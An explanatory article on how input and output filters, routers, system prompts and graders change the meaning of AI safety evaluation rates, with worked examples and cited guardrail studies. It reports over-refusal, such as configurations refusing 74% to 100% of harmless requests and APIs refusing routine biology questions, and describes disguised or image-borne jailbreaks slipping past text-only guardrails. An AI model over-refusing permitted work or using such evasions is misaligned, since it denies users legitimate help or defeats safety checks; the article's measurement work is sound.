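# How upstream filtering changes what AI safety evaluations measure

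## What happens to a prompt before a safety score counts it

A safety evaluation tests how a language model handles requests it should decline and whether it still answers those it should answer. The tester sends a set of prompts, labels each answer and publishes the result as a percentage. Developers include these percentages in the documents that accompany a new model, and outside researchers use them to compare models from different companies.

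In the products people use, other software often stands between the user and the model, which makes the percentage harder to interpret. A filter, a separate component that inspects a prompt or an answer and either passes or blocks it, may stop a request before the model receives it. A router may send the request to a different model. Interpreting the percentage therefore requires knowing whether the tester measured the *model alone* or the *deployed system*. The model alone is the trained model answering prompts with no separate filter, router or product system prompt around it. The deployed system is the model together with every filter, router and system prompt between it and the user.

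Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write a basic deployed system as a nested function, Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). The prompt P goes through one filter, the language model answers whatever comes out, and another filter inspects the answer. Many real systems have more parts. Earlier tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) tested only the model, and Xin and colleagues argue that they may have overstated how often the attacks work in practice because they left out the filters.

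### The path of a prompt

Take a single test prompt, a request for a way to open a neighbour's front door without the key.

Testers can write the prompts for a safety test by hand, generate them with another model or copy them from the logs of a real chatbot, and these methods produce very different collections. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of filters that Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, used several kinds of test sets. One of them, ToxicChat, holds prompts that real people typed into a public chatbot demonstration, and only about 7% of them are toxic. Another, XSTest, was written by hand and has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that are worded to look dangerous. A safe prompt of this kind might ask how to get into one's own flat after losing the key. Testers also remove prompts. Xin and colleagues merged five existing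 collections and removed prompts that overlapped in meaning, which left 417 harmful ones, and Artificial Analysis dropped rows that lacked usable labels.

After the tester sends a prompt, the first thing that can affect the result is the system prompt, a text that a product's operator places ahead of whatever the user types. It doesn't block prompts by itself, but it changes how the model responds, for instance by telling it to take more care with certain subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports results with and without one. When the model was reached through the API, a programming interface, with no system prompt, 96.34% of its responses to harmful prompts were harmless. On claude.ai, the company's consumer product, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, 98.54% were. The share of harmful responses was therefore 1.46% instead of 3.66%.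 The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the API figure pools runs with the model's "thinking" mode on and off while the claude.ai figure has it always on, but Anthropic attributes the improvement to the safety instructions in the system prompt.

The prompt then goes through an input classifier, a filter that checks it before it reaches the model. If the classifier flags the prompt as dangerous, it can block it, and the user gets a fixed message or an error instead of an answer. When someone other than the model's developer adds such a filter, people usually call it a guardrail. Microsoft, which rents out models through its cloud service, runs prompts through a set of classifiers that score them for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. For certain models, customers can adjust the settings separately for prompts and answers, so two companies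 renting the same model may have quite different filters in front of it. None of the four categories obviously covers burglary, so the question about the neighbour's door might well pass, while a classifier with a category for property crime might stop it.

An input classifier can act only on what it receives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with indirect injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the system later retrieves. In its example, which uses assumed probabilities rather than measurements, 80% of these attacks get past the model alone. Adding an input classifier lowers the figure only to 76%, because the hidden instruction is not in the user's prompt. Adding an output filter as well lowers it to 42%.

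A router, if the system has one, picks the model that will answer. It may use the classifier's result to send a flagged prompt to a second, usually less capable model instead of blocking it. This is called a fallback, and some commercial products use it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes one case, in which flagged prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8. The reply to a flagged prompt then comes from a model other than the one named in the results table.

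The model reads the prompt only at this point. It may decline, which is a model refusal, or answer in full or in part. An output classifier can then inspect the answer before the user sees it. According to Artificial Analysis, this check is useful because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer, which checking the prompt would not catch. Microsoft's service returns an error code for a blocked prompt, but it marks a blocked answer as filtered and usually returns it without any text.

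In the last step, which happens outside the product, a grader (a model or a fixed rule) labels each answer as harmful, harmless or a refusal. Suppose the reply explains in general terms that locksmiths use a tension wrench and a pick, and then advises calling the neighbour. One grader will count that as harmful because it names the tools, while another will not because nobody could open a door with it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) makes the general point that graders use different definitions of a successful attack, so a verdict can change while the attack and the answer stay the same. In a manual check, *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that widely used GPT-4-based grading methods overestimated the success rate of attacks by 27% on average, and traced the problem to graders that judged the answer, alone or with the question, without anything to compare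 it against.

Two graders can report very different moderation rates for the same answers. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent the same 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT, once through each company's API and once through its website (*Dual Standards*, 2026). GPT-4o, used as a grader, counted 18% of the website answers as moderated for each product, against 9% of the API answers for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. A small classifier that the team had trained to recognise censored text counted 82% of the website answers and 58% of the API answers as moderated. Both graders found more moderation on the websites. Some of the difference between their rates arose because GPT-4o compared the two answers side by side, while the classifier judged each answer separately.

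The evidence suggests that measuring the gap between API and product once is not enough to correct for it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, list nine layers at which the two routes can differ, including routing, hidden instructions, model weights and output processing. They sent identical prompts by both routes to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly using tests of ability rather than safety. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap ranged from zero to 28.4 points depending on the system and the test, and in a few cases the product scored higher. Copying publicly circulated versions of the products' system prompts into the API calls hardly changed the average size of the gap in accuracy.

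Chat products do not consistently behave better or worse than the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o's negative behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat product, while ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, was more common in the product than through the API for three of the four models, but DeepSeek's rate on one measure was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the product. Testers who want to know how a product behaves have to test that product and, as Wang and colleagues ask, report which route the prompts took.

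### The rates and their denominators

Safety evaluations often report three rates. The harm rate is the share of prompts that received an answer judged harmful. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that either a filter or the model refused. The over-refusal rate is the refusal rate among harmless prompts. Each rate has a definite meaning only if its denominator, the set of prompts it is computed over, is stated.

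A system's refusal rate depends partly on the share of unsafe prompts in the test. A system that declined every unsafe prompt and no safe one would have a refusal rate of about 7% on ToxicChat and 44% on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Harm rates also depend on the mix of prompts. If a tester adds 9,000 harmless questions to 1,000 harmful ones and calculates the rate over all 10,000, a harm rate of 3% falls to 0.3%, provided that the harmless questions get harmless answers.

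For this reason, careful testers keep two sets of prompts and report a rate for each. Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports a harmless response rate, which is 100% minus the harm rate. It measures over-refusal on a separate set of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects in the same areas and languages. Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate was 0.09% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. Claude.ai, which gave fewer harmful answers, therefore also refused harmless requests about five times as often, though still fewer than one in 200.

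Even "harmless prompts" doesn't describe a denominator precisely enough. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran text filters on two sets of harmless prompts, one ordinary and one selected because the prompts look dangerous. Their figures imply that one filter blocked about 13 of 100 ordinary prompts and 78 of 100 dangerous-looking ones. Because they tested only two sets and a handful of filters, they do not vouch for the exact rates. But a sixfold difference is too large to leave out of a report, and a vendor could truthfully quote either rate.

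They also insist on reading every harm rate alongside the matching figure for harmless prompts, because a system can bring its harm rate to nearly zero by refusing everything. On Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score in their experiments refused between 74% and 100% of the matched harmless requests.

### A thousand harmful prompts

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful prompts and a model with an input classifier in front of it. To keep the counting simple, there is no output classifier, the grader calls every answer from the model harmful, and every other outcome is a refusal.

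The filter blocks 700 prompts and lets 300 through. Of those 300 the model answers 30 and declines 270. The tester also sends the 700 blocked prompts to the model separately, with the filter off, and finds that the model would have answered 40 of them. (How to estimate that number when the filter will not come off is a matter for the recommendations on logging and reporting.)

The model alone therefore gives 70 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, a harm rate of 7%. The deployed system gives 30, or 3%. Of the 300 prompts that reached the model in the deployed system, 30 got harmful answers, or 10%. All three rates describe the same model, so a report that gives only "the harm rate" is ambiguous.

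Suppose the system sends the 700 flagged prompts to a second model instead of blocking them, and that model answers 35 and declines the rest. Users then receive 30 harmful answers from the first model and 35 from the second, so the deployed harm rate rises to 6.5%.

| What the tester measures | Harmful answers | Denominator | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Deployed system, flagged prompts blocked | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
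| First model, on the prompts that reached it | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| Deployed system, flagged prompts sent to a second model | 65 | 1,000 | 6.5% |

With blocking, the deployed system refuses 970 of the 1,000 prompts, or 97%. The filter blocks 700 of those prompts, but the model would have refused 660 of the 700 anyway, so the filter changes the outcome for 40 prompts.

Multiplying the rates at which each layer lets attacks through is a reliable substitute for a separate run only if the layers err independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states this assumption when it multiplies the rates for an attack written directly into the prompt. In its illustration, the model lets through 40% of such attacks, an input classifier 30% and an output filter 50%, which gives a combined rate of 6%. In the thousand-prompt example, the same method would give 7% times 30%, or 2.1%, but the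 true figure is 3%.

This happens because this filter and this model tend to catch the same prompts. The model would have answered 5.7% of the prompts that the filter blocked (40 of 700), but it answered 10% of those that got through. Both might catch crudely worded requests and miss cleverly disguised ones, for example. A filter built specifically to catch what the model misses could produce the opposite pattern. If a reader knows only that the model alone has a harm rate of 7% and that the filter blocks 70% of the prompts, the deployed rate could be anywhere from 0% to 7%. It would be 0% if the filter blocked all 70 dangerous prompts and 7% if it blocked none of them.

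### The general formula

Let *b* be the share of prompts that the system blocks outright, *p* the share that passes to the first model and *r* the share that it reroutes to a second model, so that *b* + *p* + *r* = 1. Let *h* be the first model's harm rate on the prompts that pass and *g* the second model's harm rate on the prompts that it receives. A fixed refusal message harms nobody, so the blocked share contributes nothing:

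deployed harm rate = (*b* × 0) + (*p* × *h*) + (*r* × *g*)

In the example, the deployed harm rate is 0.3 × 0.10 = 3% if the system blocks every flagged prompt, and 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 6.5% if it reroutes them all. If it blocks 500 of the flagged prompts and reroutes 200, and the second model still answers one in twenty of the prompts it receives, the rate is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 4%. An output classifier would reduce each term by the fraction of that model's harmful answers it catches.

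Calculating the harm rate of the first model alone requires the rates it would have had on the blocked prompts, *u*, and on the rerouted prompts, *v*. A running system never produces either rate.

harm rate of the model alone = (*b* × *u*) + (*p* × *h*) + (*r* × *v*)

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the amount by which the measured rate for the model departs from what users meet:

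difference = (*b* × *u*) + *r* × (*v* − *g*)

Blocking removes all the harm the first model would have done on those prompts, while rerouting removes only the difference between the two models. In the example, that difference is 5.7% against 5%, so rerouting lowers the overall rate by only half a point. If the second model handled the flagged prompts worse than the first, *v* − *g* would be negative, and a system that only rerouted would do more harm than the first model alone.

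Every blocked prompt counts as a refusal, while adding nothing to the harm rate. The refusal rate is therefore the blocked share, *b*, plus each model's refusals on the prompts it receives. If the filter blocks 70% of prompts and the model refuses 90% of the rest, the refusal rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 97%. If the filter instead reroutes that 70% to a second model that refuses 95% of them, the rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 93.5%. The same sum over a set of harmless prompts gives the over-refusal rate, with different values for every term. A system that blocks everything has a harm rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

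### Which figure answers which question

The 7% measures what the model's weights, its learned numbers, can do if the filter fails. It is the relevant figure when someone might bypass the filter, steal the model or run a downloadable copy without a filter. Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 5 through the API are roughly of this kind, because they exclude the real-time probes and other safeguards the company adds in production.

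The deployed harm rate of 3%, or 6.5% if the system reroutes, applies only to users who send prompts like those in the test, and most people don't. Prevalence, the frequency of a behaviour in real use, also depends on how often users send harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 were as harmful as the test prompts and the rest produced no harmful answers, a deployed harm rate of 3% would mean about 3 harmful answers per 100,000 requests.

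The 10% rate measures how often the model gives harmful answers to the prompts that reach it, which helps engineers decide what to train it on next. But it can be badly misleading as a measure of safety. Suppose the filter improves and blocks another 100 prompts, all of which the model would have declined. Users still receive 30 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, so the system is no more dangerous, but the model's rate rises to 15% because only 200 prompts now reach the model instead of 300.

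Which of these figures to use depends on the purpose. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers would find the deployed rate most useful, along with the over-refusal rate for the same configuration. A government worried about stolen weights would learn very little from either.

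## Separating a guardrail's refusals from the model's own

In the thousand-prompt example, the filter produced 700 of the system's 970 refusals, or 72%, and the model produced the rest. Zhang and colleagues say that papers about guardrails publish only the total and credit it to the guardrail. They calculated one guardrail's share of the refusals under three test conditions, and it was 0% in the first, 41% to 45% in the second and 99% in the third.

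### Counting blocks and model refusals

The guardrail was WildGuard, a freely available classifier that reads only text. Zhang and colleagues put it in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, which accept both images and text, and ran both models themselves. A company that hosts a model may add its own filter, and a tester could easily mistake that filter's refusals for the model's. Other experiments in the study added two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 (text only) and GuardReasoner-VL (text and images), as well as a third self-hosted model and five hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each combination of guardrail, model and condition used 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test collection, so each prompt counts for one percentage point.

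When WildGuard flags a prompt, the test program returns a fixed refusal message and never calls the model. Otherwise the model receives the prompt unchanged. A single prompt therefore can't produce both a block and a model refusal. To count the blocks, the team searched the stored answers for the exact wording of the fixed message. The search has to be exact because a looser one would also pick up some of the model's own refusals. A grader, GPT-5-mini, then identified the refusals among the remaining answers, with empty answers also counted as refusals. A second pass over the same answers changed the grader's count by no more than one point.

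Testers can separate a guardrail's refusals from the model's own using the answers they already store, so they don't need to query the model again and can do this for old experiments if the answers were kept. The method works only for defences that block, because a defence that rewrites the prompt or the answer leaves no fixed message to count.

People who test a product from outside have a harder task because they don't know what its filter's message looks like. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who told filter blocks from model refusals by status codes, response times and wording. Their method reached an average F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms, but they first had to probe each product to learn how it responds. Vendors sometimes mark their own blocks. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that work inside companies, lists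 the runs that a vendor's filter ended and gives every model's safety score with and without them. The filters ended only ten runs, although each model had more than 1,000, and removing the ten changed no model's rank.

### The three conditions

In the first condition, the harmful request arrived as an image. WildGuard received only a neutral sentence from the text field and blocked nothing, so every refusal came from the model. In the second, the request arrived as text disguised with one of two published methods. WildGuard received the disguised text and blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 prompts, while the models refused another 34 to 44. In the third, the model received the same disguised text, but the test program gave WildGuard the original, undisguised request, and WildGuard blocked 98.

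| What WildGuard received | Model | Blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share | Harm rate without WildGuard | Harm rate with WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence (request in an image) | InternVL3 | 0 | 91 | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| A neutral sentence (request in an image) | Pixtral | 0 | 36 | 0% | 60% | 59% |
| The disguised text, as sent (method A) | InternVL3 | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57% | 48% |
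| The disguised text, as sent (method B) | InternVL3 | 30 | 44 | 41% | 39% | 25% |
| The disguised text, as sent (method A) | Pixtral | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60% | 44% |
| The disguised text, as sent (method B) | Pixtral | 30 | 43 | 41% | 51% | 31% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | Both, with either method | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 39% to 60% | 1% |

In the last row, the models' refusals fell to about one because only two prompts reached them, not because the models became less cautious. Both tests used the same guardrail, models, prompt collection and grader, but someone who saw only the harm rates, 25% to 48% in one test and 1% in the other, would probably conclude that the second test used a better guardrail. An ordinary results table lists little beyond those four elements, so it might not show what differed between the tests.

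The first condition also differs from the other two because its requests were plainly worded. WildGuard blocked all 100 of the same requests when they were sent as text. A guardrail can therefore produce nearly all the refusals in real use, as long as users don't hide what they want. The third condition is unrealistic because the guardrail and the model read different texts.

Zhang and colleagues thought of this breakdown only after collecting the data, so the pattern could have been accidental. They therefore registered their predictions and checked them on 20 combinations they hadn't yet examined, and the predictions held. When they later collected the disguised-text data again from scratch, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the models refused 33 to 45. WildGuard again blocked 98 when given the plain request. The split is stable for this guardrail, but two models and two kinds of disguise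 are too few to say what share of refusals would come from another guardrail.

### How a guardrail comes to read the plain request

A user who disguises a request sends only the disguised version. The benchmark's file contains the plain version because the grader needs it to decide whether an answer gave the attacker what they wanted. A deployed guardrail has no such file, so it could recover the plain request only by defeating the disguise.

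In a test program, though, both texts are available, and a programmer can easily pass the wrong one to the defence. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the reference code of ECSO, a defence for models that accept images. That code builds every stage of the defence from a single prompt field. This works when the request and the prompt are the same text, but when the request is disguised, the two differ and nothing in the field shows which one it holds. A researcher who copies the code faithfully into a test of disguised requests may pass the plain text to the defence. The program still finishes without an error message, and the harm rate falls.

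The team then read the published code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark to see how common the hazard was. The benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's text in the same record without marking which is which. One program creates a field for the plain request but never reads it, so its results are sound, though a one-line change could make them wrong. Another can't have this problem because its filter checks the model's answer instead of the prompt. A third keeps the two texts in separate, documented fields, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. They found no published result that the mistake had inflated, and the only case they found was in their own measurements. The audit shows that the mistake is easy to make but gives no reason to discount other papers' figures wholesale.

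In the team's own case, the effect was large. ECSO lets the model answer, then prompts it to check whether the answer was harmful. If the check returns yes, the model describes the attached image in words and answers again using the description instead of the image. ECSO does nothing when a message has no image, so the team could measure its benefit by comparing disguised requests sent alone with the same requests sent alongside an unrelated image, which switched the defence on. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with one of the disguises, the harm rate fell from 68% to 5% when ECSO had the plain request, a benefit of 63 points. When it had only the text that the attacker sent, the benefit was 3 points, with a 95% interval from a 13-point fall in the harm rate to a 7-point rise.

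The figure of 3 is inexact because the team collected the two results on different days, and hosted models change. In a rerun that collected both versions in one campaign, ECSO with the attacker's text lowered the harm rate by 11 points, from 65% to 54%, which was still not statistically significant. The plain request increased ECSO's apparent benefit by 18 to 60 points in six of seven combinations of hosted model and disguise. In the seventh, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the benefit was slightly larger without the plain request, at 27 points compared with 24.

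Zhang and colleagues tested where the extra benefit came from by giving the plain request to one step of ECSO at a time, on InternVL3 and Pixtral. With one of the disguises, giving it to the final step, which writes the new answer, lowered the harm rate by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other. With the second disguise, no single step had a detectable effect. They had expected the benefit to come from the step in which the model checks its own answer, since a plain request should make harm easier to recognise, but giving it to that step moved the harm rate by at most 4 points in either direction. So ECSO had not become better at detecting attacks. In the final step the model was answering a plainly worded request instead of the disguised one, so the test scored the defence on a prompt that the attacker never sent.

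The size of the distortion depends on what a defence does with the text. WildGuard uses the text to decide whether to block, and the plain request lowered its harm rate by a further 24 to 47 points. SemanticSmooth has the model answer several paraphrases of the prompt, then selects a response by majority vote. It uses the text only to choose among answers the model has already written, and the plain request changed its harm rate by no more than 3 points.

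### An inaccurate filter and one that never receives the content

The zero in the first condition can hide behind a respectable refusal rate. With the harmful requests in images and InternVL3 as the model, the system with GuardReasoner-VL refused 100 of 100 requests, and the system with a text-only guardrail refused 91. On those totals the text-only guardrail looks a little worse. But GuardReasoner-VL had produced 99 of its system's 100 refusals, and the text-only guardrail had produced none of the 91. (The paper also says that InternVL3 refused 75 of these requests with no guardrail installed. That is hard to square with 91, because a guardrail that blocks nothing should change nothing, but the guardrail's contribution is zero either way.)

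InternVL3 declines most plainly worded harmful requests, so the text-only guardrail's failure caused little harm with that model. On Pixtral, which declines far fewer, GuardReasoner-VL cut the harm rate from 60% to 2% when the requests were again in images, while the two text-only guardrails left it at 59% and 61%. A company that chose its guardrail from the InternVL3 totals might not notice the difference until it switched models.

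A guardrail that blocks none of 100 harmful requests could be a poor classifier. To check, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with harmless prompts, again as text and as images. As text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 harmful prompts, 10 of 100 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 1 of 100 ordinary ones. WildGuard blocked 100, 78 and 13, respectively. Both made mistakes, but their decisions varied with the content. When the same kinds of prompts were sent as images, neither guardrail blocked any of the 300.

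A decision that never changes contains no information about the prompts. Here it never changes because neither guardrail accepts images, and the test program drops the image before calling them. If a commercial guardrail with secret workings gave the same results, they would not show whether it never received the image or received it and failed to act on it. The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. Further training on text might make WildGuard more accurate on dangerous-looking prompts, but it would not help with requests in images. Those need a guardrail that accepts images or a step that first turns the images into text.

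Evaluators also need the harmless prompts to judge the repair. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of 100 harmful images but only 11 of 100 ordinary harmless prompts in image form, so it can distinguish between them. However, it also blocked 81 of the 100 harmless prompts that look dangerous, which would be a serious problem for a product whose users often ask about medicine or crime.

### Testing the whole pipeline

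Earlier jailbreak studies had left out filters, so Xin and colleagues ran a range of published attacks on seven models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. Their main measure was the pass rate, the share of attacks for which a filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. With the strongest filters, the pass rate was below 5% in most cases, far lower than the success rates earlier studies often reported.

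PromptGuard, one of those two strongest filters, also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate check. Its low pass rate is therefore as uninformative as WildGuard's zero on images, although PromptGuard's constant decision was to block rather than to allow. The other filter was o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model that the team used for filtering. In the same check, it flagged 99% of harmful prompts and 14% of harmless ones, so its result does support the finding.

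The pass rate and the success rates in earlier studies also count different events. An attack passes if the filter misses it, even if the model then declines to answer. A user gets a harmful answer only if the attack passes and the model complies, so a pass rate of 5% means that at most 5% of those attacks get a harmful answer from the deployed system. This upper limit is useful to anyone who runs the whole system. But the pass rate doesn't measure how much of the protection came from the filter, because it leaves out what the model would have done with the prompts the filter stopped.

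### Refusals and prevented harm

The split between blocks and model refusals is also limited because, as Zhang and colleagues state, the guardrail's share of a system's refusals does not measure the harm it prevents. In their results for plainly worded text requests, WildGuard blocked all 100 prompts before they reached either model, so its share was 100% in both cases. This lowered the harm rate from 45% to zero for Pixtral, but only from 5% to zero for InternVL3, which would have declined nearly all of the requests anyway.

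The disguised requests show the same thing on a smaller scale. In front of InternVL3, with method A, WildGuard blocked 28 of the 100 prompts, but the harm rate fell by only 9 points, from 57% to 48%. If the model treated the other 72 prompts alike in both runs, 19 of the 28 blocked prompts would not have led to a harmful answer even without the guardrail. The model itself gave 34 refusals in this test, but a second grader found something harmful in 13 of them, typically because the model declined and then partly answered. About 5% of the 5,000 responses that the team classified this way were both refusals and harmful.

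The share doesn't show how often a guardrail catches prompts that the model would have answered. Karne (2026) measured this directly in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. The experiment gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model, 647 harmful requests eight times each and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Four text guardrails then judged the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. On the version of the requests that the model answered most often, it answered 340 and declined 307. Every guardrail caught a larger fraction of the declined requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4.

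Llama Guard 3 had the largest gap. It caught 26% of the requests the model declined (about 80) and 4% of those it answered (about 14), so about 85% of its blocks fell on requests the model declined on its own. WildGuard caught 63% (about 193) and 47% (about 160), so a little over half of its blocks were redundant in this way. These percentages apply to one model and one strict threshold. The important result for interpreting a guardrail's score is that both guardrails caught a larger share of the requests the model declined. This agrees with the thousand-prompt example, where the filter and the model also tended to catch the same prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of another input filter, similarly cautions testers that a filter's accuracy in classifying prompts does not by itself establish how it changes the behaviour of the complete system.

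The same split applies to over-refusal. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested two models with and without a guardrail on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Without one, Qwen2.5-VL refused 25.8% of the prompts and InternVL3 refused 59.8%. Adding each of five guardrails in turn, along with a step that converted images and disguised text into plain text for the guardrail to read, raised the rates to between 33% and 62% for Qwen2.5-VL and between 63% and 84% for InternVL3. The model therefore accounted for the starting rate and the guardrail for the increase. In all ten pairings, the number of prompts the guardrail blocked exceeded the net rise in refusals, because the model would have refused some of those prompts anyway.

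## Blocked calls, empty answers and graders that refuse

WildGuard's blocks were easy to count because the test program stored the same message for each one. Other test calls may leave the grader nothing to label, because a hosting company's own filter stops the prompt and returns an empty answer or a busy server returns an error. Sometimes the model answers but the grader refuses to judge the answer. The tester still has to decide how to count these prompts in the results.

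### Five ways to score a missing answer

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful prompts to a deployed system and gets 80 usable answers. The other 20 calls return nothing. The grader labels 12 of the answers as harmful, 60 as refusals and 8 as harmless. The tester can count the 20 empty results as refusals, count them as safe answers, score them as failures, leave them out as missing, or send the prompts again.

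Scoring the 20 blanks as failures can mislead in a safety test. Many test programs give a safe response 1 point and an unsafe one 0, so a program that also records 0 for an error counts the blanks as harmful answers. For the retry, suppose a busy server caused 12 of the blanks and a filter caused 8. On the second attempt, the 12 prompts produce 2 harmful answers, 9 refusals and 1 harmless answer. The filter blocks the other 8 again, and the tester counts those as refusals.

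| Treatment of the 20 blanks | Harm rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as refusals | 12% | 80% |
| Count as safe answers | 12% | 60% |
| Score as failures, alongside harmful answers | 32% | 60% |
| Leave out as missing (denominator 80) | 15% | 75% |
| Retry, then count lasting blocks as refusals | 14% | 77% |

The same system's harm rate is 12% if none of the 20 blanks count as harmful and 32% if all of them do. The rate can't fall outside that range, so a tester who never learns what happened to the blanks can at least publish both figures.

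The best way to handle an empty answer depends on what caused it and what the tester wants to measure. If a filter blocked the prompt, the block counts as a refusal by the deployed system, because the user got no answer. In a test of the model alone, it is a missing value, which the tester can get only by rerunning the prompt with the filter off. A server error gives no information about the system's or the model's safety, so the tester should retry the call.

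Retrying a call after a filter blocks it is more questionable. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, describes an option to repeat calls that a content filter has stopped, since a prompt near the filter's decision boundary may pass on another attempt. This makes sense in a test of ability, but in a safety test it means the result describes a user who retries blocked prompts rather than one who tries once. If a filter stops a prompt nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, the prompt gets through 10% of the time on one attempt but 34% of the time with up to three retries.

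### How test software records a block

Anthropic's API signals a refusal in three ways: a special stop reason when a classifier interrupts the answer, a 400 error when the input fails a validation check, and ordinary text when the model itself declines. The validation checks include one for copyright, so a 400 error isn't always a decision about safety. According to Google Cloud's *process blocked responses*, the reply to a blocked prompt has a field describing the block but lacks the field that normally holds the answer. A test program that reads only the answer field will find no answer.

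Zhang and colleagues count empty answers as refusals for this reason. The rule works for measuring the whole system's refusal rate, but it doesn't distinguish a hosting company's blocks from the model's own refusals. Microsoft's *refusal scorer*, part of a toolkit for testing AI systems by attacking them, follows the same rule and records the reason "Content was filtered, constituting a refusal." In Microsoft's demonstration, the scorer also labels an off-topic answer a refusal when it is given the task. A tester who keeps only the label therefore can't tell blocks, model refusals and off-topic answers apart, although the stored reasons might show the difference.

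DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a benchmark for AI agents, uses a judge model to score each response 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The content filter on DataRobot's gateway sometimes blocks the call to the judge because the call contains an adversarial prompt. The benchmark treats these blocked calls as inconclusive. The agent has already responded by then, so a score of 0 would record that it complied with a harmful request when it may have declined.

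Inspect's default is closer to the failure option. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that when a safety classifier on one of Anthropic's Claude 5 models declines a request, Inspect records the stop reason as "content_filter". Unless the tester has set up retries or a second model (whose answers raise other scoring questions), the test item is still scored, typically as zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". In a hacking exercise, a zero normally means the model couldn't do the task, so a tester who overlooks the stop reason would underestimate what the model can do without the classifier. In a safety test that gives 1 for a safe response, the same zero would make the system look more harmful than it is.

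Testers can configure Inspect to treat a classifier's refusal as an error instead. The error message includes the category, such as cyber or bio, when the provider supplies one. By default, the first error stops the whole evaluation, so a tester who wants a complete record must also set it to continue after errors. Testers can configure the grader separately, so that only refusals by the tested agent raise errors.

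HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, has changed its handling of blocked content several times. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a copy of the framework's release notes, lists improved handling of blocked Gemini content in version 0.5.1, handling for Azure OpenAI's content filter in 0.5.5, and a fix in 0.5.6 to how the AIR-Bench benchmark treated empty responses. The entries don't give the scoring rule. Different versions of HELM may therefore score the same blocked answer differently, and a reader comparing two results needs at least their version numbers to check.

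### Service errors and unexplained blocks

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times, with instructions that described an authorised security test. An early draft gave Claude Sonnet 4 a refusal rate of 42%, but Erdem rechecked the logs and found that none of the recorded refusals was real. Anthropic's service had run short of capacity, and 91 of 1,135 calls had returned error 529, "overloaded". The control program retried rate-limit errors but logged every other failed Anthropic call as a refusal. At least one overload error occurred in 42 of the 100 runs.

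An upstream filter almost certainly blocked these calls. All 91 log entries contain the same error text, and the errors came back in half a second on average, while real answers took between 2.2 and 5 seconds. In one run, Claude carried out four steps of the attack before the fifth call failed under the same instructions.

The mislabelling also changed the experiment. When the program detected an apparent refusal in the first two steps, it reminded the model that the test was authorised, and when it detected one later, it ended the run. Claude broke into all three services on the server in 61 runs, including all 58 without an overload error, so all 39 failures came from runs that the errors had disrupted. Changing the labels corrects the refusal rate, but it can't show what Claude would have done in the steps it missed.

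These errors were not spread evenly over time either. Claude's success rate against the web service fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the second 50. Erdem tested the models one after another over several days, so a comparison that ignored the errors would partly have reflected when each model ran.

In other cases, even a careful reading of the logs can't establish the cause. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes an earlier test in which APIs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine biology questions more often than questions written to hide a biosecurity risk. A safeguard should do the opposite, but LatchBio could not determine which component was at fault, because an input classifier, a check on the model's internal activity and an output classifier can all lead to the same API-level block.

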